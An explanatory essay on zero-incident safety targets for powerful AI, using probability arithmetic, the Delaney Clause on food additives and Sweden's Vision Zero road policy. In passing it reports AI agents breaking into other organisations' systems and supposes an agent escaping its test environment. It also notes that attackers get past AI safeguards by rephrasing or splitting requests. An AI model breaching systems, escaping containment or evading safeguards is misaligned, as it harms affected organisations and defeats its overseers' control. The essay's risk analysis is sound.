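# Zero-incident targets for powerful AI: feasibility, precaution and acceptable risk

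## What a zero-incident target is, and the arithmetic behind it

A zero-incident target is a goal or rule that no incident of a specified kind should occur. Some laws and safety programmes set such targets, while others name a level of risk and treat anything below it as acceptable. The choice has returned to public argument because artificial intelligence (AI) agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, two American developers, broke into other organisations' computer systems in 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (2026).

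OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a September speech that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology" (The News International, *Altman says AI accidents are coming*, 2026). After Altman later made a similar remark, Illinois governor JB Pritzker replied that Altman should not be the one to decide which "bad things" humanity has to accept (Cybernews, *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash*). The dispute is partly about who has the authority to accept a risk on other people's behalf, and partly about the factual question of whether anyone can avoid such accidents altogether. Elementary probability theory helps with the factual question.

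### Incidents, near misses and risk

Most of the argument concerns frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents pursue their goals with little or no human oversight. An agent can therefore do damage before anyone checks what it is doing.

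An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or goes beyond what its operators authorised. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), use a narrower definition. Their "AI incident" requires actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. They call an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a hazard, and this category includes near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, counts near misses as incidents, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

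A serious incident is one above a stated level of severity, which differs between laws. The OECD paper sets the level at a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or comparably grave damage to rights, property or the environment. It lets each jurisdiction define "serious" for itself. The European Union's AI Act uses a similar list. California's law on frontier developers, SB 53, uses the term "critical safety incidents", and The Future Society counts a model evading its developer's control as one of them.

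These details determine whether a developer has a clean record. If an agent escapes its test environment, reaches the open internet and does nothing further, it has exceeded its authorisation, which is an incident in the wide sense. Under the OECD's definitions, it is a hazard, not an incident. The developer could truthfully report one incident or none, and a zero target that doesn't specify a definition lets the developer choose which to report.

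Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place, and a risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely a harm of a given severity may be. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They argue that a company that deploys a model necessarily accepts some risk, whether or not it has written down how much. They also quote the EU AI Act, which requires that the residual risk of high-risk AI systems be "judged to be acceptable", wording that presupposes some risk will remain.

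### Three meanings of zero

People who argue about zero often have different things in mind.

A zero-incident target can be a legal prohibition, like the law against murder. Every murder breaches that law, and although murders still happen, no legislature responds by setting an acceptable annual number. A prohibition defines what counts as wrongdoing and what sanction follows, without predicting that nobody will break it. The Future Society describes "red lines" for AI in this way, as thresholds that nobody may ever cross.

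Zero can also be a long-term goal that guides design. Engineers who hold this goal treat each incident as a fault in the system and ask what change would have prevented it. An incident does not breach the goal, but a run of similar incidents with no redesign in between would count as failure.

Zero can also be a performance measure, used to judge a manager, a contractor or a hospital department. An honest report of a single incident is then enough to miss the target, which gives people another reason not to report. The Future Society finds that organisations already have weak incentives to disclose AI incidents, since disclosure brings legal liability, regulatory scrutiny and damage to reputation.

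Altman's remark that accidents are unavoidable is a reason to doubt that a score of zero can be achieved, but not a reason to abandon zero as a design goal. In the same speech, he cited the American aviation regulator and accident investigators as models to copy. Whether the remark also counts against a prohibition depends on what the law would prohibit. A ban on causing harm can remain in force despite occasional breaches, but a ban on releasing any system that might cause harm would rule out every system whose accidents are unavoidable.

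### Zero incidents and zero risk

The number of incidents is different from the probability of incidents, which nobody can observe directly. Anyone can get the number from the record afterwards, provided the reporting is honest.

If you roll a die three times, there is a 58% chance of seeing no six. Even if you see none, the chance of a six on the next roll is still one in six. Similarly, a record of zero incidents does not show that the risk is zero, though zero risk would guarantee such a record.

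Surgeons faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) observed that surgeons who had taken up keyhole surgery were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their series of operations. Eypasch and colleagues replied that an event can still happen even if it is absent from a series. We can calculate how much evidence a clean series provides, starting by treating the risk as known and the record as unknown.

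### The chance of a clean record

Let p be the probability that a single use of a system ends in an incident. A use might be one question to a chatbot, one flight or one task for an agent. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − p. If the uses are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next, the chance that all of N uses go well is the product of N such factors:

P(no incident) = (1 − p)^N

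For small p there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1 − p is very nearly −p, so the logarithm of the whole expression is about −Np, and

P(no incident) ≈ e^(−Np)

The expected number of incidents is Np, where N is the number of uses and p is the chance of an incident per use. The chance of having no incidents depends only on Np. If p is one in a million and people use the system a million times, Np is 1 and the chance of no incidents is e^(−1), or about 37%. Raising that chance to 95% over the same number of uses requires an Np of about 0.051, so p must fall to about 5 in 100 million, roughly a twentieth of its original value.

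*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example, a million uses with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output each time, to illustrate how rare behaviour surfaces at scale. A footnote in the paper treats Np as the chance of at least one harmful output, which would make that chance 1. This approximation works only when Np is far below 1. In this example, the expected number of harmful outputs is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%.

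| Uses (N) | Expected incidents if p is one in a million | Chance of a clean record | p needed for a 95% chance of a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1 in 195,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 1 in 1.95 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 1 in 19.5 million |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 195 million |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | effectively none | 1 in 19.5 billion |

The bottom row applies to chatbots, since people send language models billions of queries a day. By contrast, a facility that runs a dangerous procedure only twelve times, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident each time, has about a 99% chance of never having one. Whether accidents are unavoidable therefore depends on Np, so they can be unavoidable for one technology and avoidable for another with a higher p.

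A developer can make a zero target realistic by lowering p or N. Lowering N means restricting who may use the system and for what. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Altman considered such restrictions and rejected them, arguing that people would lose far more good than harm. A developer can also narrow the definition of an incident. Because p is much smaller for deaths than for harmful answers, a target of zero deaths may be realistic at an N that makes zero harmful answers hopeless.

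Laboratory tests show the effect of repetition. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safety training, to five small models that anyone can download. When they took only the model's most likely answer to each request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, the share with at least one harmful answer rose to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on this test, it rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repeated sampling revealed a p too small to notice in a single try. These models are much less capable than frontier models, though, and a harmful answer is not in itself an incident in the world.

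In practice p varies from one use to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, write the chance of at least one failure as 1 minus the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). As long as each p is small, the chance of a clean record depends almost entirely on their sum. For testing, though, how that sum is spread matters a great deal, and they find that a few queries often account for much of the risk. If ten requests in a million each fail one time in ten and the rest never fail, the expected number of incidents is again 1 and the chance of a clean record is 35%, close to the earlier 37%. But a test that draws a thousand of the million requests at random will miss all ten dangerous ones 99 times out of 100.

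### What a clean record proves: the rule of three

Usually nobody knows p, and the only evidence is a run of N uses without an incident. The textbook margin of error doesn't work in this case because it shrinks to zero when there are no incidents, which wrongly implies that incidents are impossible.

A better method asks which values of p the clean record makes implausible. If p were large, N uses would very probably have produced an incident. Find the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

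(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so Np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/N

Any p above 3/N would have had at least a 95% chance of producing an incident. Statisticians therefore take 3/N as the 95% upper bound on p and call this the rule of three. Eypasch and colleagues credit the rule to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and recommend it for series of more than thirty patients. For thirty patients, the exact bound is 9.5% and the rule gives 10%.

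The bound is an upper limit on p, and the true value may be far lower. Knowledge of how a system works may justify a lower figure, but a record of zero incidents alone does not. The bound is also deliberately pessimistic, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several such bounds, for instance by multiplying the bounds for separate safeguards.

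After a million uses without an incident, then, p could still be as high as three in a million, and a second million uses could bring three incidents on average. For a 95% chance of no incident over a million uses, p must be no higher than about 5 in 100 million. By the rule of three, it takes about 58 million uses without an incident to establish that, so the trial has to be about 58 times as long as the period it is meant to cover. AI tests, by contrast, cover far fewer uses than deployment does. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, and deployment at billions a day. If a thousand test queries produce no failures, p could still be as high as three in a thousand, which would mean three million failures over a billion uses.

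Their own remedy is to measure the probability that each test query produces the bad behaviour, even if it has not yet done so, and to extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to larger deployments. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse came within a factor of ten of the true risk. This improves on counting failures, but an error of up to a factor of ten is large for anyone who has promised zero incidents.

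### When the formulas fail

Both results assume that the uses are independent and that conditions stay the same.

Independence fails when many uses share a flaw, as copies of one AI model do. In the extreme case, all million uses succeed or fail together. With p at one in a million, the chance of a clean record is then 99.9999% instead of 37%, but the only other outcome is a million incidents at once. The clean record is also much weaker evidence, because a million uses that must all turn out alike provide no more information than one. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, studied less extreme cases, with nuclear plant and self-driving cars as examples. They found that assuming independence is sometimes still cautious enough, and that in some scenarios a run with no failures justifies less confidence than a run with a few. One possible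 explanation for the second result is that a run with no failures can be a sign that the tests were repeating one another.

Conditions change whenever a developer releases a new version, gives an agent a new tool or opens the system to a new group of users. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely in one environment and then moves to another, and they give its old record less weight in the new environment. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewordings of a request could shift the probability of a harmful answer from a language model by several orders of magnitude.

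An adversary deliberately breaks both assumptions. Ordinary users come across dangerous requests at random, but an attacker searches for the request with the highest p and repeats it. If one phrasing in a billion works half the time, the average p over ordinary traffic is negligible, but an attacker who knows that phrasing needs only two attempts on average. No amount of incident-free use by ordinary people limits that attacker's chance of success. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of attacks on AI safeguards has been falling but remains relatively high, and that users can sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

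## Food additives: the Delaney Clause and zero cancer risk as law

Since 1958, American law has banned any amount of a food additive that causes cancer in people or animals. This rule is called the Delaney Clause, after the congressman James Delaney. The clause is a strict form of zero target because it applies before anyone has fallen ill. An additive that has caused cancer in a laboratory rat is illegal even if it has never harmed a person.

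### The rule of 1958

The Delaney Clause grew out of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) decision to allow small quantities of the pesticide Aramite in food, although it was known to cause cancer. Delaney told Congress that the decision had opened a door which "should be slammed shut and locked", according to *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a later ruling on pesticides by the Ninth Circuit appeals court.

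A company may use a new food additive only if a government regulation permits it, and officials may issue that regulation only if the additive is safe. For most hazards, officials can use their judgement, considering how much of the substance people will eat, what else in the diet acts in the same way, and how wide a safety margin to leave. The Delaney Clause removes this discretion for cancer. If scientists decide that an additive causes cancer in an appropriate test, officials must refuse it, regardless of how small the risk is or what benefits the additive has. Congress put almost the same words into the law on colour additives in 1960.

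Arthur Flemming, then the health secretary, defended the zero-risk rule to Congress by saying that nobody knew how to establish a safe dose of any carcinogen, so officials had no basis for choosing one. He added that people were already exposed to some carcinogens they could not avoid, which made it more important to keep out the avoidable ones. If science later found a way to set safe doses, he said, the government would ask Congress for the power to do so. The D.C. Circuit appeals court quotes this testimony at length in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a ruling on two cosmetic dyes.

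### Better instruments, stricter rule

The rule then grew stricter as instruments improved, without Congress rewriting it. The law counts as an additive anything that may reasonably be expected to end up in food, including traces from packaging, and the D.C. Circuit observed that a minute amount of any substance will pass from a bottle into the drink inside. In practice, this matters only if a chemist can detect the substance. If a food contains a tenth of a part per million of a carcinogen, an instrument that reads down to one part per million would detect nothing, while one a thousand times as sensitive would reveal an illegal additive, even though the food and the risk are the same.

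Laboratories were also testing more substances. The cosmetics industry told the D.C. Circuit that scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958 and, by 1978, 37, along with more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

Toxicologists give very large doses to a small number of animals because tests at ordinary doses would need too many. By the rule of three, if none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the risk could still be as high as about 6%. Ruling out a risk of one in a million at the doses people eat would take about three million rats. Large doses reveal carcinogens that would otherwise be missed, but they provide little information about the risk at ordinary doses. Under the clause, a finding of cancer at a large dose is enough to ban an additive.

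A law banning any AI model that can be made to give a certain harmful answer would become stricter in the same way, because the kind of repeated sampling Angell and colleagues used reveals more such answers.

In March 1977 the FDA announced that it would ban saccharin under the Delaney Clause because the sweetener had caused bladder tumours in rats at high doses. Saccharin was then the only sugar substitute widely sold in the United States, and dieters and people with diabetes protested. That November Congress kept the clause but imposed a moratorium on the saccharin ban and required a warning label instead. It renewed the moratorium several times and dropped the label in 2000, after government scientists had concluded that the rat tumours probably had little bearing on people.

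### Benzene and the meaning of "safe"

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had no Delaney Clause to enforce, but it tried to create a similar rule for workplaces. It presumed that no level of exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set each limit at the lowest level industry could feasibly meet. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and solvents that causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million in workplace air to 1. Industry sued, and in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit.

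No opinion won a majority. Four justices, led by John Paul Stevens, reasoned that OSHA's statute required "safe" workplaces, not "risk-free" ones, so the agency had to find that workers faced a significant risk before tightening a limit. A fifth, William Rehnquist, voted against the limit because he thought Congress had given the agency too much power without guidance. The other four dissented.

Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well call a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. The agency would have to draw its own line between these two risks, which differ by a factor of a million. He added that it need not wait for deaths or scientific certainty, and that it could make cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists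 supported them.

OSHA might have won its stricter limit on those terms, so requiring a number does not always favour the laxer rule. An industry witness had estimated that the old limit would cause at most two deaths among 30,000 workers every six years. Over a 45-year working life, that is up to 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, a risk far closer to Stevens's petrol example than to his glass of water. But OSHA declined to rely on the estimate and said nobody could measure the benefit precisely. The justices faulted OSHA for never finding the risk significant, but did not decide whether it was.

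### Two dyes and the de minimis exception

By the 1980s the FDA had come to trust its own risk estimates. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, by the agency's former chief counsel Richard Cooper, traces this change through a series of earlier decisions. In August 1986 the agency approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for cosmetics used on skin, hair and nails. Both had caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated a user's lifetime cancer risk as at most one in 9 million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17.

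The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid both dyes, but relied on the old legal doctrine that the law does not concern itself with trifles. A risk small enough to ignore under this doctrine is called de minimis, and the FDA proposed to set the threshold at a lifetime risk of one in a million. The industry calculated that eating one peanut every 250 days would carry a one-in-a-million risk if the peanut contained the permitted level of a natural mould toxin.

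If all of the roughly 240 million Americans of the time had used the red dye at the rate the panel assumed, the panel's worst case would have been about 27 extra cancers over their lifetimes. For the orange dye, it would have been 0.013, or about a one-in-80 chance of a single case in the whole country. The FDA's cut-off of one in a million would have allowed up to 240 cases. A product can therefore meet a de minimis rule and still miss a zero-incident target.

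Public Citizen, a consumer group, challenged the approvals. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were trivial but ruled against the FDA "with some reluctance". Courts may read a de minimis exception into a statute when that serves the statute's purpose, but here Congress had given officials discretion over every hazard except cancer. A House committee had also rejected scientists' proposal to let experts approve minute amounts of a carcinogen. The court also rejected the FDA's fallback argument that a dye with a trivial risk to people did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, even if it gave animals tumours.

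The judges saw that the strict reading could make people less safe. The clause covers only cancer, so a manufacturer barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million cancer risk could switch to a dye that is poisonous in some other way and carries a one-in-10-million risk. As far as the court could tell, nobody had pointed this out to Congress.

### Pesticides and the worse substitute

The same problem arose on a larger scale with pesticides. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set limits for residues on raw crops by weighing risks against benefits. If processing concentrated a residue above the raw limit, as can happen when grapes are dried into raisins, the residue legally counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied. The EPA would then refuse the pesticide on the raw crop as well.

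The National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a committee study requested by the EPA, found that the agency had used the clause to reject new pesticides with weak cancer risks but had never used it to withdraw an old one. Farmers therefore kept using older products that were more dangerous than the ones the EPA had rejected. About 90% of the estimated cancer risk from pesticides in food came from uses approved before 1978.

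The committee then estimated how much of the risk from 28 pesticides four different rules would remove.

| Standard for cancer risk | Residues that trigger a ban | Estimated risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | On raw or processed food | 100% |
| Zero | On processed food only | 55% |
| One in a million | On raw and processed food combined | 98% |
| One in a million | On processed food only | 35% |

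In the "processed food only" rows, a ban also covers the raw crop. The National Research Council stressed that a consistent one-in-a-million standard would remove 98% of the estimated risk, compared with 55% under the Delaney Clause. But those two rules differ in which foods they cover as well as in how much risk they allow. When the coverage is the same, a zero-risk rule removes more risk than the numerical standard (100% versus 98% for all food, and 55% versus 35% for processed food only). The advantage of the numerical standard is that it would have withdrawn only 32% of the permitted uses to remove 98% of the risk, whereas a zero-risk rule for all food would have withdrawn every use and left some fruit and vegetable growers without a workable fungicide. All these figures are rough, because the committee assumed that every food carried the maximum legal residue, and it warned that estimates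 of how strongly a pesticide causes cancer could vary by orders of magnitude.

Nine suspected carcinogens made up about 90% of fungicide sales, and farmers could generally replace one with another, so withdrawing one at a time could raise the total cancer risk if farmers switched to a more dangerous one. The same could happen under a numerical limit if a regulator judged each product alone. The older pesticides, by contrast, stayed in use because the EPA held new pesticides to a standard that it did not enforce against products already on the market. A zero standard that applied only to new AI models would create the same danger if people kept using older models with weaker safeguards.

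In 1988 the EPA adopted a de minimis policy of its own, which the Ninth Circuit struck down in 1992. The case concerned four pesticides whose permitted uses included raisins, tomato products and cottonseed oil. The EPA cited the National Research Council's findings in its defence, but the judges replied that neither they nor the agency could replace Congress's scheme with a more enlightened one. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand, and EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might face a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*.

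In 1996, Congress passed the Food Quality Protection Act, which removed pesticide residues from the clause's scope and set one standard for residues in raw and processed food, a "reasonable certainty" that no harm will result. The standard includes no number, so the EPA still has to decide how much certainty is reasonable. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* notes that, contrary to widespread reports, the act did not repeal the Delaney Clause, which still governs other food additives.

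### Red No. 3

The FDA was still applying the clause in January 2025, when it withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets, cakes and some medicines, after consumer and health groups petitioned for a ban. High doses had caused thyroid tumours in male rats.

The FDA did not think Red No. 3 dangerous to people. Its order in the Federal Register (2025) states that the dye meets the general safety standard of "a reasonable certainty of no harm". The tumours arise through a hormonal effect to which rodents are far more sensitive than humans, and they did not appear in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs. The order puts the highest human intake at 1/210 of the dose that had no harmful effect in rats, although the figures it gives, 0.25 and 35.8 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, differ by a factor of about 143. The FDA still concluded that it had to withdraw approval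 "as a matter of law", and it had no power to consider whether manufacturers had a good alternative.

Food makers have until January 2027 to reformulate, and drug makers until January 2028. The FDA (2025) also said that the evidence did not support claims that the dye puts people at risk. By the FDA's own assessment, then, applying the zero rule to this dye will bring almost no gain in safety.

### The case for an absolute rule

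Defenders of the clause can reply that "almost no gain" is itself a risk estimate, and that such estimates are a weak basis for settling the matter. Scientists fill the gaps in their data with assumptions, and the D.C. Circuit noted that choosing among them is partly a policy decision. If the panel had understated the potency of Red No. 19 by a factor of 100, an error well within the range that the National Research Council described for pesticides, the risk would have been one in 90,000, far above the FDA's cut-off. The panel tried to err on the side of caution, which makes so large an understatement less likely. But companies with products to sell also produce risk estimates, and one of the two assessments of the cosmetic dyes came from the trade association seeking their approval.

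An absolute rule also leaves officials less discretion for lobbyists to influence. The FDA had that discretion when it allowed Aramite in food. Under the clause, a manufacturer can't win approval by persuading officials that its product is worth a small risk. It has to ask Congress publicly for an exemption. Flemming wanted this because he thought elected representatives should decide whether to relax the rule. Governor Pritzker's objection to Altman rests on a similar view of who may accept a risk for everyone else.

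The clause's simplicity is a more limited advantage. Officials do not have to argue over how large a risk is, but they still have to decide whether a substance causes cancer, and the National Research Council found that the EPA spent considerable resources on long disputes over that question. The rule also depends on officials to enforce it. The FDA concluded in 1990 that Red No. 3 caused cancer in rats and ended its use in cosmetics, but allowed it in food for another 35 years.

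The clause is easiest to defend where the banned product matters little. Delaney said food colours have "no value at all, except so-called eye appeal", and the D.C. Circuit thought their low value helped to explain why Congress had chosen an absolute rule. Congress lifted the ban for saccharin and pesticides, when dieters, people with diabetes and farmers stood to lose products they relied on, but it has never done so for dyes.

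## Road traffic: Vision Zero and the standard for driverless cars

In October 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a policy whose long-term goal is that nobody should die or suffer serious injury in road traffic. The goal guides the people who build roads and set speed limits. Unlike the Delaney Clause, it bans nothing, and a fatal crash does not mean the government has broken the law. In *This is Vision Zero*, Sweden's transport administration, Trafikverket, compares roads with workplaces, railways, shipping and aviation, where it "goes without saying" that nobody should die in an accident.

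### Speeds the body can survive

The engineering starts from the assumption that people will keep having accidents. Claes Tingvall, then a senior Swedish road safety official, and Narelle Haworth set out the reasoning in *Vision Zero* (1999). They treat injury much as a toxicologist treats poisoning, with mechanical force as the dose. If the force on the body stays below the threshold for serious injury, a crash may wreck the car but the people in it will recover. The target of zero therefore applies to deaths and serious injuries, not to all crashes.

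The force of a crash depends heavily on speed because a car's energy rises with the square of its speed. A car at 50 km/h carries 2.8 times as much energy as the same car at 30 km/h. Tingvall and Haworth worked out the highest speed at which people could be expected to survive each kind of crash, assuming well-designed cars and belted occupants.

| Type of road | Worst crash to expect | Highest speed |
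|---|---|---|
| Street shared with pedestrians | Car hits a pedestrian | 30 km/h |
| Junction | Car hits another car from the side | 50 km/h |
| Undivided road | Two cars collide head-on | 70 km/h |
| Road where neither side-on nor head-on crashes can happen | Other crashes | 100 km/h or more |

An engineer who wants a higher speed limit has to remove the type of crash that makes it dangerous. In 1998 Sweden began putting steel-cable barriers down the middle of wide rural roads, with an overtaking lane that alternates between the two directions. Drivers hit the barriers fairly often, so an agency trying to minimise all crashes might have rejected the design, but deaths on these roads fell by roughly 80%.

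Tingvall and Haworth acknowledged limits to what designers can do. They thought it might be unrealistic to build a road that is safe for people without seat belts, and that a car would probably never protect its occupants in a head-on crash with a truck above a certain speed. Better cars and roads would allow higher speed limits, so they expected the car industry and road designers largely to determine future speed limits.

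Vision Zero also changed who is held responsible for a road death. Authorities had usually looked for the road user's mistake. Trafikverket's *Vision Zero* places the ultimate responsibility on those who design the system, including road agencies, vehicle makers, legislators and the police. Road users still have to follow the rules. But if they fail because they lack knowledge or ability, or do not accept the rules, the designers must take further steps to prevent deaths, as Ekman explains in a presentation on the policy. This responsibility is mainly political and professional. Swedish courts still punish drivers, and a death at a junction does not in itself make the road engineer criminally liable.

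### What happened to Swedish road deaths

In 1997, 541 people died on Swedish roads. In 2025, 203 did, the fewest since the Second World War, according to the official statistics in Trafikanalys' *Vägtrafikskador 2025* (2026). A small part of this 62% fall comes from a change in counting, because the statistics have excluded suicides since 2010. There were 21 suicides on the roads in 2024, according to Trafikverket's *Kort sammanfattning av Analysrapporten 2024* (2025). Including them would have raised that year's total from 213 to 234.

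Progress was slow at first. Parliament's first interim target was at most 270 deaths in 2007, but 471 people died that year. Deaths fell by 13% in the decade after the policy began, compared with 30% in the seven years before it. They then dropped sharply, to 266 in 2010. The current interim target is at most 133 deaths in 2030. To reach it from 203 in 2025, Sweden would have to cut deaths by about 8% a year, compared with the 5% cut it made in 2025.

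Much of Sweden's decline in road deaths would probably have happened without Vision Zero. Cars became safer everywhere, and in Great Britain, where the national government set no zero target, annual deaths fell 55% between 1997 and 2024, from about 3,600 to about 1,600. Sweden's fell 61% over the same period.

The locations of the remaining deaths are better evidence for the engineering. Trafikanalys found that deaths in 2025 were most common on roads with limits of 70 or 80 km/h and uncommon on the fastest roads. Sweden's fastest roads generally have separated carriageways, but many of its 80 km/h roads do not. That speed is above Tingvall and Haworth's limit for a head-on crash. The death figures are consistent with the theory but do not prove it, because they do not adjust for how much traffic each kind of road carries. Of the 203 people who died, 95 were outside a car, truck or bus, including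 all nine children.

### Helsinki's year without a death

Finland adopted its own zero vision in 2001. Heinz (2025) reported in *How Helsinki cut traffic deaths to zero with smart planning* that nobody died in traffic in Helsinki, a city of almost 690,000 people, from July 2024 to July 2025. More than half the city's streets had a limit of 30 km/h, and the city had 60 fixed sites for speed cameras, mostly on faster roads. Roni Utriainen, a traffic engineer for the city, told Heinz that the lower limits were one of the key measures but would not have been enough alone.

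Luck looks like a poor explanation for that zero. An earlier city report, *Liikenneonnettomuudet Helsingissä 2020–2022* (Utriainen, 2023), recorded eight deaths in 2020, six in 2021 and five in 2022, with an average of five a year from 2018 to 2022. If the average had stayed at five and each death was independent of the others, the chance of no deaths in any one year, chosen in advance, would be e^(−5), or 0.7%.

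But nobody chose the year in advance. The run began in July, just after the last death, and newspapers noticed it because it had reached twelve months. At a steady average of five deaths a year, a decade has about a 27% chance of containing a death-free stretch of at least twelve months. Many cities are also this size or smaller, and reporters write about the ones that reach zero.

Under the rule of three, one year without deaths cannot rule out a true average of three deaths a year. Helsinki's interim target for 2030 is fewer than three, so that year alone does not show that the city has reached the target, let alone zero. Euronews' *Zero deaths* (2026) attributes the result to a metropolitan area of 1.4 million people, but Heinz and Utriainen counted deaths in the city, which has half that population. A zero for the larger area would have been much harder to reach by chance.

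Helsinki had been unlucky earlier. The city had aimed to halve road deaths by 2020 from their 2008–10 level. Deaths in 2020 were 4% above that level, but the average for 2019–21 was 26% below it. Utriainen warned that chance can greatly affect a single year's figure. Between 2017–19 and 2020–22, Helsinki's death rate rose from 7.3 to 9.6 per million inhabitants a year, while Stockholm's fell from 9.7 to 5.1. Neither change is strong evidence of a real shift in road safety.

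Even so, Helsinki's traffic deaths have fallen over the decades, from 84 in 1965 to 20–30 a year in the 1980s and about seven a year in the 2010s, according to RoadSafe, a road safety organisation. *Metropola europeană care nu a înregistrat niciun deces din accidente de circulație*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul relaying a report from 2026, mentions another nine consecutive months without a death. At five deaths a year, a given nine months would pass without a death only 2.4% of the time. Two such runs close together suggest that the underlying rate has fallen below five, though they don't show how far.

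Gotland, a Swedish island county of about 61,000 people, is a clearer example of reaching zero by luck. Nobody died on its roads in 2025, yet its death rate over the past ten years is among the highest of any Swedish county. Even at the national average rate, a county of its size would average only 1.2 deaths a year and would have none in almost one year out of three.

### The slogan in American cities

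New York was the first American city to adopt Vision Zero, in 2014. Its road deaths fell from 299 in 2013 to about 250 in 2024. Los Angeles followed in 2015 and promised to reach zero by 2025, but deaths there rose from 186 in 2015 to about 300 in 2024.

In Austin, Texas, another Vision Zero city, traffic deaths rose 2% in 2025, to 99, while serious injuries fell 28%, according to the City of Austin's *Severe crashes show downward trend in 2025*. Two extra deaths are well within ordinary year-to-year variation, so the fall in injuries is a better guide to whether Austin's streets are becoming safer. Traffic deaths nationwide fell an estimated 7% that year, to 36,640, according to federal figures in Overdrive's *Traffic fatalities trend down in 2025* (2026).

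A city can adopt the goal but lack the means to pursue it. Texas law forbids cities to use automatic speed cameras, so Austin cannot copy one of Helsinki's main measures. State governments also control many of the fast, wide roads that run through American cities. Based on the table above, we should expect deaths where drivers continue to pass pedestrians at 60 or 70 km/h, even in cities that have adopted the goal.

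### Can it be rational to aim for zero?

Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, raised the main economic objection to Vision Zero in *Can injury prevention efforts go too far?* (1999). Money spent preventing the last few road deaths might have saved more lives elsewhere. If one safety measure costs €2 million for each life it saves and another costs €20 million, then €100 million saves 50 lives on the first and five on the second. A government that funds the second instead of the first because it has promised zero road deaths saves 45 fewer lives.

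Elvik took the point further, arguing that a country might eliminate road deaths and still end up with more deaths in total, because a very expensive programme would make it poorer and poorer people tend to die earlier. The size of this effect depends on how strongly income affects mortality, which is hard to measure, but the simpler version of the objection doesn't depend on this effect.

Governments usually make such comparisons with the value of a statistical life, the total amount a large group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that prevent, on average, one death among them. If a million people would each pay €2.50 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of death, the value is €2.5 million. Finnish road planners use €2,564,500 for a death and €1,269,100 for a serious injury, in 2018 prices, and Utriainen uses these values to estimate the cost of Helsinki's crashes. So Helsinki,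 which has a vision of zero road deaths, also works with a finite value for preventing one.

In principle, the value determines when to stop adding safety measures. Elvik (2014) describes the best use of each measure as the point where one more unit costs as much as the benefit it brings. He adds that nobody can locate this point precisely, because costs and benefits are uncertain and researchers poorly understand how measures interact. Analysts can give only a range of outcomes, so replacing zero with an optimal number of deaths would likely lead to a dispute over the number.

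Cost-benefit analysis can also justify doing far more than governments do. In another report, Elvik (1999) estimated that Norway could prevent about 180 road deaths a year, without raising its safety budget, through measures whose benefits exceeded their costs. About 300 people a year were then dying on Norwegian roads, so a follower of Vision Zero and a cost-benefit analyst could have supported many of the same measures until deaths fell to about 120. Norway had around 100 road deaths a year in the early 2020s, so an "acceptable" level fixed permanently in 1999 would now be too lenient.

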